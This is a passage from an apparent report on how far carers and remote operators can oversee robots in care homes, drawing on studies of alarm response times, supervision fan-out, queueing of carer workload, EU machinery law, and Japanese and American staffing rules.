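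| Falls, Californian memory care, no alerts | 26 | Mean 35.3 min, median 7.6 min | Up to 214 min before instant alerts began |
| Falls, same homes, instant alerts | 141 | Mean 7.0 min, median 2.8 min | 33 waits of 10 min or more |
| Alarms pressed after falls, Belgian care residences | 14 | Mean 8 min | Up to 33 min |
| Bed-exit alerts, **hospital** ward | 1,416 | Mean 46 s | 229 more alerts still on after 5 min |

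The hospital study is the only one of these that compares shifts, though a hospital ward is a poor guide to a care home because it usually has more nurses per patient and they work closer together. Nurses took 42 seconds on average by day, 44 in the evening and 57 overnight. Hospital nurses may not be aware of such a difference. In *Perspectives of staff nurses*, a survey in four American hospitals, they estimated that they answered call lights in 3.57 minutes by day, 3.70 in the evening and 3.42 at night.

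There is much less evidence about nights in care homes. In the Californian homes, 65% of the falls in bedrooms and bathrooms happened between 8 pm and 8 am, but Bayen and colleagues do not report night-time waits separately. In New York, responses were slowest just before dinner, so a home cannot assume that slow responses are a risk only at night.

*Artificial Intelligence–Powered Digital Health Platform and Wearable Devices Improve Outcomes* reports a pilot of wearable devices in assisted living. At the start, staff took an average of 580 seconds to acknowledge an alert and 764 seconds in total to reach the resident. By the end, these averages had fallen to 350 and 500 seconds. In both periods, at least 70% of the wait came before anyone acknowledged the alert, so shortening the walk to the resident would not have saved much time.

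### What an average leaves out

According to Ky Free Press' *Warramunda answers the call faster than nation*, an Australian care home answers calls in an average of 1 minute 27 seconds, less than half the "Australian standard". The newspaper gives that standard as 3.57 minutes by day, 3.70 in the evening and 3.42 at night. These are exactly the figures that American hospital nurses estimated for themselves, so beating them is not evidence that the home is quick, though it may well be.

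Even a correct average response time is a poor measure of safety, because it doesn't show how long the slowest responses take. A home that answered 95 calls out of 100 in half a minute and the other five in 20 minutes would average about a minute and a half. If a robot fault would injure someone in five minutes, staff would come too late in one case out of 20.

Real response times are skewed in this way. Before the Californian homes had alerts, half of the residents who fell got help within 7.6 minutes, but very long waits raised the mean to 35 minutes. Falls with a carer already in the room, 17% of the total over the whole study, counted as waits of zero and lowered the mean. In hospitals, *The contribution of staff call light response time* averaged each ward's call-light logs by month, but the results were still so skewed that it sorted them into ten equal groups before analysing them.

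Averages also depend on which data researchers leave out. Balaguera and colleagues excluded the 229 alerts (14% of the total) that nurses had not switched off within five minutes, because nurses had been seen helping patients first and dealing with the alarm later. This explanation is reasonable but may not cover every case. If each of those patients had waited five minutes, including them would have raised the average from 46 seconds to 81.

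Long waits also cluster at busy times. Ali and Li describe mornings when many residents tried to get up at once and several alarms sounded together, while each assistant was with someone she could not leave. A robot that fails at such a time will get one of the slowest responses of the day. A more useful figure for a home is the share of responses that take longer than the time to harm, calculated separately for each hazard and shift.

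### A robot about to hit a resident's foot

The delivery robot whose sensor no longer detects low objects might drive at 0.5 metres a second, need half a second to brake, and normally stop 30 centimetres short of an obstacle. If its sensor worked, it would start to brake about 43 centimetres from a resident's foot, so a carer has no reason to think anything is wrong until it passes that point. If it drives on, it reaches the foot 0.85 seconds later. *A Study in Zucker* (2023), which tested small service robots among people, treats anything under 1.5 seconds from a collision as potentially dangerous.

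A carer who already has her thumb on a remote stop and reacts in 0.53 seconds would halt the robot three or four centimetres from the foot. If her reaction were slow, at 1.42 seconds, she would be too late. A carer three metres away without a remote would also be too late, because walking to the button takes almost two seconds.

Slowing the robot down is only a partial solution. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes an outdoor cleaning robot that moves at 0.3 metres a second. At that speed the time to harm rises to 1.25 seconds, which is ample for a carer whose thumb is already on the button but too short for anyone who has to walk. Beauchamp (1989), in *A study of human performance*, derived a limit of 0.17 metres a second for industrial robots from tests of how people respond to an unexpected movement. A meal robot at that speed would take about three minutes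 to travel a 30-metre corridor, a delay few homes would accept at lunchtime.

Only automatic protection is reliably fast enough here. ARRNet's *Safety* (2025), a British test procedure for farm robots that travel at 0.5 to 1 metre a second, requires a robot to react within half a second of detecting an obstacle and to stay at least 30 centimetres away from it. To meet both requirements at 0.5 metres a second, the delivery robot would have to detect the foot from about 68 centimetres away.

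Because the sensor that should have prevented the collision has failed here, the robot needs a second sensor that does not share the fault, or a bumper soft enough to make contact harmless. Staff can still help much earlier, by checking the sensor routinely. It may have drifted weeks before the robot hit someone's foot, and a check during that time would have given staff days to act instead of 0.85 seconds.

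### A resident sitting without support

Suppose a robot helps a resident sit up on the edge of her bed and then withdraws its arm too soon. Assume she can sit unaided for about a minute before she starts to slide. Some residents could manage much longer and others only a few seconds, so a home would have to assess each person.

A carer beside the bed has enough time to step in. Even if she took 19 seconds to notice, as the coffee customers did, five to decide and two to step in, she would be supporting the resident's weight after 26 seconds. She should not use up the rest of the minute. In the Belgian recordings, residents hit the floor an average of 1.9 seconds after losing their balance, and the slowest fall took 3.8 seconds, so only someone within arm's reach can catch a resident who has begun to topple.

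A carer elsewhere in the building would probably come too late. Even the hospital nurses, who had alerts on their phones, took an average of 57 seconds to respond overnight, which leaves almost no time for the robot to detect the problem or for the nurse to take hold of the patient. The median response in the Californian homes took 2.8 minutes, and by then the resident would already have fallen.

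A remote operator might see the problem sooner and could move the robot's arm back behind her if it still worked. But the operator cannot steady her, and a badly aimed arm could push her off the bed. Oversight of this hazard therefore requires a carer at the bedside with both hands free.

### A missed fall and a wrong reminder

A human override cannot prevent the impact of a two-second fall, but it can prevent a long wait on the floor, which can lead to dehydration, pressure sores and pneumonia. In the Californian study, residents could not get up alone after 98% of the falls. We assume that serious harm from lying on the floor begins after an hour.

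If the monitoring system raises an alert when a resident falls, staff usually arrive well within the hour. If it wrongly shows her in bed, almost all of the delay comes before anyone knows she has fallen. On a night shift with checks every two hours, she would lie on the floor for an hour on average, and for up to two hours, before anyone found her. Before the Californian homes had alerts, 8 of 26 residents who fell spent more than an hour on the floor.

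Staff cannot rely on residents to call for help. Bayen and colleagues cite an earlier study of people over 90 in institutions who could not get up after a fall. Of those with an alarm, 94% did not use it. The Belgian residents who did press theirs took 70 seconds on average.

Nursing home residents fall 1.7 times a year on average, according to *Robots in Nursing Homes*, so a home with 60 residents can expect about 100 falls a year. If its monitoring system missed one in 20, then about five times a year a resident would lie undetected until somebody happened to look.

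A person elsewhere can oversee this hazard because there is time to phone someone. That person needs evidence besides the monitor's output, such as a camera image or a sound from the room, and a carer must still be free to go to the room. Where residents do not want cameras, more frequent checks can replace them.

A wrong reminder can allow even more time for an override. Suppose someone enters the wrong schedule at nine in the morning, and at eight in the evening a companion robot tells a resident to take tablets she has already had. A nurse or pharmacist in another building could have checked the day's reminders and corrected this one by lunchtime.

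Once the robot has spoken, staff have much less time to act. We assume here that the resident swallows the tablets within five minutes. If the robot could recognise its mistake and call staff, they would often arrive in time, but in the Californian homes nearly a quarter of responses took ten minutes or more even with instant alerts. After she swallows the tablets, a nurse may have anything from minutes to hours to act, depending on the medicine.

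### Whether faster alerts solve the problem

Makers of monitoring systems can fairly reply that old technology causes these long waits. With instant alerts, no resident in the Californian study spent more than an hour on the floor. Better call routing may also help. In the hospital model in *An ontology-based nurse call management system (oNCS) with probabilistic priority assessment*, nurses took up to 16 minutes to reach bathroom calls under the existing system, but at most 40 seconds when the system chose which nurse to call.

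Alerts are very useful against hazards that take many minutes to cause harm. They shorten the time it takes to alert staff and for staff to notice, but leave the rest of the response time much as it was. Between the months without alerts and the months with instant ones, staff in the Californian homes only reviewed recordings of falls each week. The median wait had already fallen to 2.4 minutes by then, slightly less than the 2.8 minutes with instant alerts. The alerts seem to have removed the worst delays without making the typical response any faster. With or without alerts, staff took about seven minutes to get a resident comfortable after reaching her, often because they needed a second person to lift her.

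An alert does not guarantee a response either. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, a study of hospital intensive care, nurses silenced, ignored or were slow to deal with 58% of alarms. Intensive care has unusually many alarms, but care homes have alarms too, and each new robot adds more.

Even an instant alert would come too late for anyone who had to walk over to stop the robot about to hit a foot. An alert before the danger begins helps more than a faster one afterwards. The hospital's sensor pad could warn nurses when a patient stirred or sat up, before she tried to leave the bed. Designers can also give people more time to prevent harm or make a late response less harmful. For MammoBot, the breast X-ray robot, Stefanakos and colleagues wrote safety requirements partly to reduce reliance on people acting at the right moment. A lifting robot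 could follow the same principle by calling the second carer before it starts and waiting until she is in the room to lift, so that if she took seven minutes, the resident would just spend seven more minutes in bed.

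## How many robots one person can supervise, on site or remotely

A carer who supervises several robots may be late for one because she is dealing with another. Fan-out is the number of robots one person can supervise without neglecting any of them. Engineers estimate it from neglect time, which is how long a robot performs acceptably unattended, and interaction time, which is how long a person needs to put it right once it signals that it needs help.

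In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich draw a robot's performance as a curve that falls from the moment its user looks away. Neglect time is how long the curve takes to drop below a minimum the user has set. For a laundry robot in a care home, the minimum might be that it is still moving and not blocking a door.

Suppose such a robot runs for 54 minutes on average before it gets stuck, and a carer needs six minutes to walk to it, free it and walk back. Each cycle lasts an hour, so the robot takes up a tenth of her time. Olsen and Goodrich call this share the robot's attention demand:

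**attention demand = interaction time ÷ (neglect time + interaction time)**

If one robot takes a tenth of her time, ten robots take all of it. Fan-out is therefore 1 divided by the attention demand, which simplifies to:

**fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1**

For the laundry robot, that is 54 ÷ 6 + 1, or 10. The extra one is the robot she is freeing while the other nine run by themselves.

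A high fan-out does not necessarily mean a good robot. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot has a longer neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but gets less done. Neglect time also depends on the user, since people who distrust a robot intervene sooner. Each additional robot makes the others harder to supervise, because the person has to remember what all of them are doing.

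### Adding the time a robot waits

The formula assumes that somebody starts helping the moment a robot needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected it by adding waiting time:

**fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1**

If the stuck laundry robot waits 12 minutes before a carer sets off, its fan-out falls from 10 to 4.

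A robot that needs help may wait because its supervisor is busy with another robot or has not noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell measured both delays in an experiment where 12 people each supervised four simulated drones. Operators took 82 seconds on average to deal with a drone's problem. Drones waited 35 seconds while the operator finished with another, but problems the operator had not noticed went on for 264 seconds. A carer washing a resident would probably take even longer to notice a problem, because she isn't watching a screen.

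Counting these waits cut the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped the operator. The estimate fell least with software that carried out routine actions unless the operator vetoed them within 30 seconds. Operators using another version, which highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes, became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they missed drones that needed them. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. Cummings and Mitchell offer the corrected formula as an upper limit, not a forecast.

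### People whose only job is supervising robots

Recent studies suggest that one person can supervise quite a few machines. In preliminary tests for *FleetScape* (2026), each drone needed its pilot about once every 263 seconds. Half of these interventions were launches of recharged drones, which took about five seconds each. The rest took 38 to 51 seconds. At those rates, one pilot could supervise roughly nine to twelve drones.

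*Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much help a single robot needed while it learned to handle objects. In the most demanding of four tasks, it needed 42 seconds of help in about 23 minutes. The paper estimates that ten such robots would keep one operator busy 31% of the time in that task and 8.5% in the easiest. Nobody tested this with ten robots, and the paper warns that averages do not limit how many robots call for help at once or how long they wait. *HELP* (2026) describes a working arrangement in which two people supervise twelve robots in training.

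These supervisors have no other job, and a paused robot can wait for them without hurting anyone. But carers have residents to look after and often cannot leave them. A hospital nurse quoted in *Nurses' experiences with continuous vital sign monitoring on the general surgical ward* described getting alerts on her phone while helping someone to walk: "You can't leave the patient at all at that moment". The day-shift care assistants whom Ali and Li observed in New York nursing homes were each responsible for 8 to 13 residents.

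Calls in a care home also cluster at busy times such as early morning, whereas the formula spreads them evenly. Several robots can get stuck at once, for example when the Wi-Fi drops or a lift breaks down.

A robot that is holding a resident cannot safely wait for help, so it needs a carer with it throughout. That carer can supervise only that robot, however rarely it fails. If getting the resident down takes two carers, one carer per robot is too few.

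### Two carers and forty residents

Suppose two carers look after 40 residents at night. The residents need help 14 times an hour in total, or about once every three hours each, and the average visit takes six minutes. That makes 84 minutes of work an hour. The two carers have 120 minutes between them, so they are busy 70% of the time. These figures are invented, and a home would need to use its own.

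The home now buys laundry robots like the one above, which get stuck after 54 minutes on average and take six minutes to free. The waits below come from a standard queueing model in which calls for help arrive at random, jobs vary in length and carers answer calls in the order they arrive.

| Laundry robots | Share of time the carers are busy | Average wait for a resident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 6 min |
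| 2 | 79% | 9 min |
| 4 | 87% | 14 min |
| 6 | 93% | 23 min |
| 10 | 99% | 52 min |

Although the simple formula allows ten robots per carer, six would already take up all 36 minutes a carer has spare each hour, and residents would wait almost four times as long as before. Waits rise so steeply because carers use their spare time to catch up after a busy spell, and each robot leaves them less of it.

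If carers always put residents first, residents would wait seven or eight minutes with four robots. That is still slightly longer than without robots, because a carer who has started to free a robot has to finish. The robots would wait roughly half an hour, which does no harm if they stop at the side of the corridor but is unacceptable if one is blocking a fire door.

Waits get much longer when a task needs both carers. Suppose one of them finds a resident on the floor and asks her colleague to help with the hoist, so nobody can answer a call for 20 minutes. In that time, nearly five residents will call on average, and there is about a three in four chance that at least one of four robots will get stuck. Clearing the backlog takes about another 18 minutes, even if nobody else calls.

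Ali and Li saw staff run across the unit to find a second person to help with a lift, because they had no other way to reach each other. A home could at least send its laundry robots back to their base whenever a two-person task begins. It could also run them only at quieter times of the night.

Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. If the same limit applied to carers, the two in this example would not have time to supervise even one robot. It may not apply, since those operators sat at screens and care work is far more varied. But the queueing model also suggests that a home should measure how busy its carers already are before deciding how many robots they can supervise.

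### Alarms

Each robot's calls to staff add to the risk of alarm fatigue, in which people start to respond slowly or not at all because they hear too many alarms, most of which need no action.

Sensors that detect a person getting up are common in aged care. The research review *How Staff, Patients, Residents and Families Perceive Mobilisation Alarms for Preventing Falls* reports that 21% to 75% of residents had them in homes that later tried to reduce their use.

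Bed sensors can produce a very large number of warnings. *Falls and Nursing Workload in Hospitalized Older Adults With Delirium* compared two kinds in hospital. A pressure mat gave about 12 warnings per patient per day, and a radar sensor gave about 10. With the radar, there was roughly one fall for every 850 warnings. In many of the other cases the patient really was getting up and a nurse may have prevented a fall, so this ratio is not a false-alarm rate. If 15 of the 40 residents in the example had radar sensors and got up as often as those patients, their carers would receive about six more calls an hour. Most residents probably get up less often than patients with delirium.

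In *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, Kamo, Oyama and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system that raised an alert when a ceiling camera appeared to show a fall. They monitored seven people with Parkinson's disease and similar conditions in a Japanese care facility for 6,272 hours, and checked the alerts against video. The system caught 39 of the 74 falls, and 55% of its alerts were false. After an update, it caught 23 of 34 falls among the remaining residents, and 58% of its alerts were false.

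At the study's overall rate, 40 rooms would produce about three false alerts in a ten-hour night, which two carers could handle. The greater danger is that carers learn to expect nothing wrong when they respond. Ignoring the system would be a mistake, because it found almost twice as many falls as the staff recorded. However, all the residents in the study had fallen in the past year, so the rates may be quite different elsewhere.

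Ali and Li found that staff in one home had muted the call console in one unit and covered the console in another with a file. Some staff left their pagers at the nurses' station. One type of console could show only one room number at a time, so each new call hid the previous one. If a robot sent messages to this type of console, a message about a blocked wheel could hide a call from a resident in the bathroom.

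Poor routing also wastes staff attention. In the three homes studied in *Implementing monitoring technologies in care homes for people with dementia*, every alarm went to all the pagers or wall units in the building. Staff also set off bed alarms by accident while caring for the resident.

Alarm fatigue can be severe in intensive care. One patient's monitors produce 150 to 400 alarms a shift, and only 5% to 13% of them lead to any clinical response, according to *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units*. In a study cited in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

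Better fall detectors would only partly help. *AI in Long-Term Care* argues that a fall detector is reliable only if somebody acts on its alerts in time. Another review, *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, found no firm evidence that such systems reduce falls or injuries. A robot should therefore interrupt carers only for problems that need their attention soon. It can add less urgent problems, such as a low battery or a late delivery, to a list they read between jobs.

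### Handing supervision to a remote operator

A remote operator isn't also caring for residents, so they can start on a problem within seconds. If a remote operator dealt with half of the problems in the night-shift example, residents in a home with four robots would wait about 10 minutes instead of 14.

Remote helpers in a laboratory managed close to half. In *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026) had a nursing robot collect medicines from shelves while two people solved sudoku puzzles. One sat near the robot wearing an augmented-reality headset. The other worked remotely, with two camera views and buttons for commands such as "grasp" and "set aside". The researchers staged failures, and each time one of the two had to leave the puzzle and help.

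People on site fixed 99% to 100% of the problems assigned to them within the time limit. Remote helpers fixed 40.5% when software assigned the problems at random, and 55% when it chose the more suitable helper for each one. In an earlier study by the same team, remote helpers took 40 to 90 seconds per problem, while people on site took 10 to 50 seconds. Remote helpers also could not move objects too large for the robot's gripper.

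The experiment probably overstates how well on-site help would work at night. The 20 participants were young adults who could put down a puzzle at any moment, and nobody had to walk far to the robot. A carer behind a closed bedroom door might take ten minutes to come. But when a wheel is caught in a rug or a resident is trapped, the remote operator still has to call her.

If a remote operator could free laundry robots as fast as a carer does, they could look after about seven before being busy 70% of the time. An operator who served several homes could also use a quiet spell in one to help another. The twelve robots in *HELP* still needed a supervisor on site, who watched them, reset them and used a portable keyboard to call for a takeover. A second supervisor only drove robots remotely. In a care home, a carer would do the on-site job.

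Long shifts may tire remote operators. *From Canada to Japan* (2025) found that people who controlled robots between the two countries reported a low workload, but that mental demand rose by about 15% in the second session. The paper suggests breaks during longer use.

Distance also delays the operator's view and commands. If the picture arrives half a second late and the stop command takes another half second to reach the robot, a delivery robot moving at 0.5 metres a second travels an extra half metre. With that delay, a remote operator cannot prevent a collision that is a second away.

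The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires a remote-controlled machine to stop automatically if it receives no validation signal within a set time. If a care home's network fails, all its remotely driven robots therefore stop together, and the carers have to deal with them without the operator's help. A home that relies on remote operators still needs enough staff to cope with an outage, or robots that can all wait safely until it ends.

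### The supervisory function in European law

Section 3.2.4 of Annex III to the Machinery Regulation covers remote supervision of autonomous mobile machinery, which means machinery that can travel and work in its area without constant operator involvement while performing all its essential safety functions itself. A corridor delivery robot seems to fit that definition.

"Where relevant", such a machine must have a supervisory function that gives a supervisor a complete and accurate view of its operation, movement and safe positioning, and alerts her when a dangerous or unforeseen situation requires intervention. She can use it only to start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state, so she cannot use it to steer a robot's arm through the rest of a transfer. The machine must not be able to operate if the function is not active.

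The function must accept those commands only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the machine's protective devices are working. Read literally, that applies to the stop command too, so a failed camera could disable the remote stop. The robot therefore has to protect people without the supervisor, and the regulation requires its control system to perform the safety functions by itself, even while carrying out a remote order. The robot must also run in an enclosed zone, detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both if the risks require it, which in a care home corridor means detecting people.

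The regulation defines supervision as "remote non permanent surveillance", so nobody has to watch constantly. Section 3.2.4 sets no limit on how many machines one person may supervise and no deadline for responding. A maker could meet its requirements with a tablet that shows the robot's position, a camera view and any alerts. If the home then gives that tablet to a carer who spends most of the night in residents' rooms with the door shut, the robot gets little real oversight even though the supervisory function is on.

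### Cameras in bedrooms and bathrooms

A remote operator who must see the robot's surroundings will also see the resident, perhaps undressed or on the toilet. If the home switches the camera off to protect the resident's privacy, the operator may not be able to tell whether it is safe to move the robot. For a robot that works in bathrooms, the simplest solution is to have a carer in the room supervise it instead of a remote operator.

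Some nursing home staff already check bedrooms by camera at night. In *Experiences of using surveillance cameras as a monitoring solution at nursing homes*, staff described using the picture to decide whom to help first and whom to leave undisturbed. They could do so because they knew the residents. For example, some residents regularly walked around their rooms at night, and staff did not go in if they saw that all was well. An operator at a robot company who has never met the resident would find this harder to judge. The staff also thought that cameras could not replace human care.

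A less revealing picture might be enough for some tasks. The Japanese fall detector processes images inside the camera and reduces a person to 18 points on the body. Such an outline could show an operator that somebody is lying in a robot's path, but it would not show whether a robot's arm is pinching a resident's skin or pulling on a catheter. The home could also block the operator's view until the robot calls for help, have a carer or the resident approve each viewing, and record who looked and for how long.

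### When remote and on-site staff disagree

A carer might pause a delivery robot because it is upsetting a resident. The remote operator, seeing an empty corridor, might assume the pause was a mistake and restart the robot. The supervisory function permits a remote start, so the regulation would not necessarily prevent this. If the carer had pressed the emergency stop, the operator could not restart the robot until someone released the button by hand.

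Mavridou and colleagues distinguish between rules for who controls a robot at a given moment and fixed limits that preserve human authority throughout. The power to stop a robot should be one of the fixed limits. Either the operator or the carer should be able to stop a delivery robot without the other's agreement, because the operator may know of a brake fault and the carer may see a resident's foot in the way. Restarting the robot is riskier, so when a resident is nearby, only someone who can see the resident should be able to approve a restart.

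This rule does not work for a robot that is holding a resident, because stopping it may cause harm. The carer can feel whether the resident is slipping and hear whether she is in pain, while the remote operator may have better information about the motors. The carer should normally decide whether to hold the resident, lower her or finish the move, and the operator should tell the carer what the robot can still do. They will have only seconds to act, so before the robot lifts anyone, the home and the operator's employer have to agree on who decides.

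## What robots do to staffing and workload in care homes

Care homes usually buy robots to save staff time, but supervising a robot also takes staff time. Supporters of care robots expect the hours saved on carrying and checking to go to residents, which would also leave somebody free to step in when a robot fails. Critics expect carers to spend those hours looking after the robot, or managers to cut the hours from the rota. Decent evidence supports parts of both views, although very little of it measures hours.

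### Jobs in Japanese homes with robots

Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024) provide the most detailed data in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*. They surveyed Japanese nursing homes in 2020 and again in 2022, asking about each home's robots, the tasks those robots did, staffing, contracts and quality of care.

Homes that added robots tended to add staff too. In their summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, the researchers report that a 10% increase in robots was associated with roughly 0.3% more caregivers. The link was strongest for monitoring robots. The average home had 7.7 of these in 2020, and doubling that number was associated with about 1.2 more caregivers or nurses. Employees also became less likely to quit.

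Care seemed to improve as well. Homes that added robots, especially monitoring robots, used restraints less, and their residents had fewer pressure sores, which people get from lying too long in one position. The think tank ITIF's *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024) puts the drop in pressure sores at 26%. The drop in restraint use is plausible because staff who get an alert when a resident stands up have less reason to restrain her. But robots that help residents move around were associated with more falls.

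Most of the extra workers were non-regular staff, who have temporary or part-time contracts and fewer benefits. ITIF reports a 3% decrease in full-time care workers. Lee said that robot use was associated with more demand for less experienced employees and less for experienced ones (The Robot Report, *Robots in nursing homes can improve patient care, employee retention, finds study*, 2025). Lower turnover helps oversight by keeping carers who have learned a robot's faults, but part-time carers get less practice at stopping it than full-time carers do.

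None of this proves that robots caused the changes. Well-run homes may buy robots and also treat their staff better. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2017, 59% of homes with robots were trying to keep staff by improving wages, compared with 45% of homes without. The pandemic also disrupted care homes between the two surveys. Lee and colleagues adjusted for management practices and local conditions, but a questionnaire captures only some of what makes a home well run.

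Eggleston and colleagues used subsidies as a natural experiment to better estimate how robots affect staffing. Their data cover 857 Japanese nursing homes in 2017, 26% of which had a robot. Each prefecture planned to subsidise between zero and slightly more than one robot per home, and homes in prefectures that planned more subsidies were much more likely to have a robot. If those plans affected staffing only by putting robots into homes, any extra staff in the prefectures that planned more must be due to the robots.

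Under this method, robots raised the number of care workers by an estimated 28% and nurses by an estimated 39%, with all of the increase on non-regular contracts. Homes also became less likely to report trouble keeping staff.

These effects are surprisingly large. The average home had 42 care workers, so 28% is about a dozen people, while the subsidies typically paid no more than about $1,000 per robot. A plain comparison found only 4% more care workers in homes with robots than in homes without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Eggleston and colleagues suggest that homes struggling to hire are more likely to buy robots, which would hide the benefit in such a comparison. That may explain some of the gap between the two estimates. Prefectures keen on robots may also have helped their homes in other ways that the data do not capture.

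More employees do not necessarily mean more care, either. The survey did not record hours, and a home that splits one full-time post between two part-timers gains an employee but no extra hours. Eggleston and colleagues acknowledge that full-time-equivalent staffing may not have changed. An earlier analysis, which Stanford HAI (the university's AI institute) summarised for a talk, also used the subsidies but found that overall staffing changed little and turnover rose among regular care workers. It seems fairly safe to conclude that these robots did not lead Japanese homes to employ fewer people, but it is not known whether residents got more hours of care.

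### Work that robots add

Surveys of this kind easily miss the work that a robot creates, because no job title covers it. In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright describes this extra work at a Japanese nursing home where he observed trials of three robots. Staff soon stopped using Hug, a lifting machine, because wheeling it from room to room took too long. Pepper, a humanoid, led exercise sessions, but residents joined in only if a carer stood beside it, copying its movements and repeating its instructions. Residents liked Paro, a robotic seal, but staff had to monitor it. One resident tried to pull off its fur, and another would not eat or go to bed without it.

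The Barcelona home that tried out Temi had similar problems, although the thirty residents who took part came from the sections for healthier people. Ramirez-Nethersole went there about two days a week to observe, and often ended up helping to run the robot. When residents tried to chat with Temi, it sometimes responded as if they had asked for medical or emergency help, and it nearly always failed to answer their questions.

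These accounts cover only two homes, and neither shows how many hours staff spent on the robots. The technology has also improved. A companion robot with a current language model can handle small talk that Temi could not, so carers should have less rephrasing to do. They would still have to charge and clean the robot, free it when it gets stuck on a rug, and persuade frightened residents that it is harmless.

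Opinion surveys are more favourable. Eggleston and colleagues asked managers at more than 700 Japanese homes in January 2020, and 88% agreed that free-standing transfer robots reduce the physical burden on workers, while 72% agreed that monitoring robots relieve mental stress. Workers were less enthusiastic. In a Japanese government survey that the same paper cites, 42% of those who had used monitoring robots found the work less of a psychological burden, and 32% said they made fewer visits to residents' rooms. The German trial of Navel, the talking robot, found no measurable relief.

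Lifting aids and talking robots probably affect workload differently because a lifting aid takes over part of a job that carers have to do anyway, while a talking robot often adds an activity that somebody has to set up and attend.

A home could find out whether its own robots save staff time by timing both the work they save and the work they create. The laundry robot in the earlier example needs six minutes of a carer's time for every hour it runs. If it makes one trip an hour and each trip saves a carer an eight-minute walk, the home gains two minutes an hour. If it makes a trip only every two hours, the home loses two minutes an hour. Even the gain may be worth less than it looks, because a carer can choose a quiet moment to carry laundry but not when the robot gets stuck.

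### Japan's exception to the staffing ratio

Japanese care homes must normally have the equivalent of one full-time nurse or care worker for every three residents who need care. The 2024 fee revision lets "specified facilities", mainly private homes whose fees include care, have 0.9 instead.

For a home with 60 such residents, the minimum falls from 20 full-time posts to 18. Two full-time posts are about 80 hours a week, enough for one carer to work a ten-hour shift every night. Because the ratio is an average over all shifts, a home that uses the exception in full could cut those hours from its night shifts.

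The idea came from the care operator SOMPO Care, which proposed in December 2021 that technology could let homes maintain the quality of care with fewer staff than the minimum, according to a 2023 note from Japan's Cabinet Office. The government put the idea in its regulatory reform plan six months later. The health ministry then ran projects in fiscal 2022 and 2023 to measure how care robots affected productivity, and drew on the results when drafting the exception.

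To qualify, homes must use several kinds of technology, such as monitoring devices, divide tasks sensibly among staff, and try out the new arrangement for at least three months. Hiroshima Prefecture's guide for applicants explains that a committee then compares data from before and after to check that care has stayed safe and work has become lighter. Draft wording from the ministry (厚生労働省), in *第233回介護給付費分科会でのご意見を踏まえた審議報告記載事項の見直し案*, requires the committee to include staff who give care and forbids a home to go below the staffing level it reports after the trial.

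An important weakness of the trial is that the home must keep to the normal ratio of one to three throughout. The committee can therefore find out whether the technology saves work, but not whether 18 people can cope when a monitor fails, two residents fall and a robot blocks the corridor. The home first operates with the smaller staff after approval. A better test would include some shifts at the reduced level, with extra staff in the building who step in only if needed.

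A slide from the city of Toyonaka lists the required safety measures:

- adequate breaks and attention to working conditions
- emergency cover, mainly from staff who live nearby and can come in
- regular equipment checks, involving the maker
- staff training
- visits in person to residents who need them

These measures are sensible. Emergency staff on call at home can help with a hoist or a long power cut, but not with a resident who will slide off her bed in a minute.

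Training slides that the city of Yokohama prepared in July 2026 still list the exception, which allows some homes to operate with fewer staff. The slides also describe a supplement from the same fee revision for homes that keep a nurse on duty or sleeping in at night.

The exception may not change much in homes that already employ more people than they must. The custodial nursing homes in Eggleston and colleagues' 2017 sample had 1.2 residents per nurse or care worker, far better than three to one. But those are a different kind of home, and the figure counts part-time workers the same as full-time ones.

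### Who is on duty at night

Japan has also relaxed its night rules, which matter more for oversight than a weekly average. A conventional special nursing home with 26 to 60 residents normally needs two staff at night. Since 2021, it has needed only the equivalent of 1.6 if it has monitoring devices for every resident, gives all night staff headsets or similar equipment, and takes certain safety measures. At least one person must always be on duty, so a home can leave one carer alone for up to 40% of the night. The 2024 revision gave rehabilitation homes a similar option.

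Other countries have very different staffing levels. Pennsylvania requires at least one nurse aide for every 15 residents overnight and one for every 10 by day. In Germany, a 2015 survey by Witten/Herdecke University found an average of about 52 residents per carer at night. A legal minimum is not strictly comparable with an old average, but a robot that needs a carer within five minutes would be a greater risk in the German homes.

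At the call rate assumed in the earlier night-shift example, 30 residents would take up all of one carer's time, even without any robots to attend to. If she finds someone on the floor and needs a second person for the hoist, she has to wait for a colleague to come in.

Monitoring devices also change the kind of work that night staff do. Carers can plan their rounds and put one off for ten minutes, but they cannot plan when alerts will come, and several may come at once. Fewer rounds may therefore reduce the total work but still leave a lone carer with more than she can do when that happens.

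### The American staffing minimum

The United States no longer has a federal minimum number of care hours for nursing homes. A 2024 rule would have required 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day, according to HHS, the federal health department. At least 0.55 hours had to come from a registered nurse and 2.45 from nurse aides, and a registered nurse had to be on site around the clock. In a home with 60 residents, the 3.48-hour minimum would have meant an average of nearly nine staff on duty at any time.

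The government never enforced it. Two federal district courts struck down its main provisions, and in July 2025 Congress barred enforcement until 30 September 2034. CMS, the agency that runs the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid, then repealed the hourly minimums and the round-the-clock nurse requirement, effective 2 February 2026. A home again needs a registered nurse for only eight consecutive hours a day, according to CMS's *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025). A licensed nurse, who may have less training, must be in charge of each shift. Homes can obtain waivers from both requirements, but many states set their own minimums.

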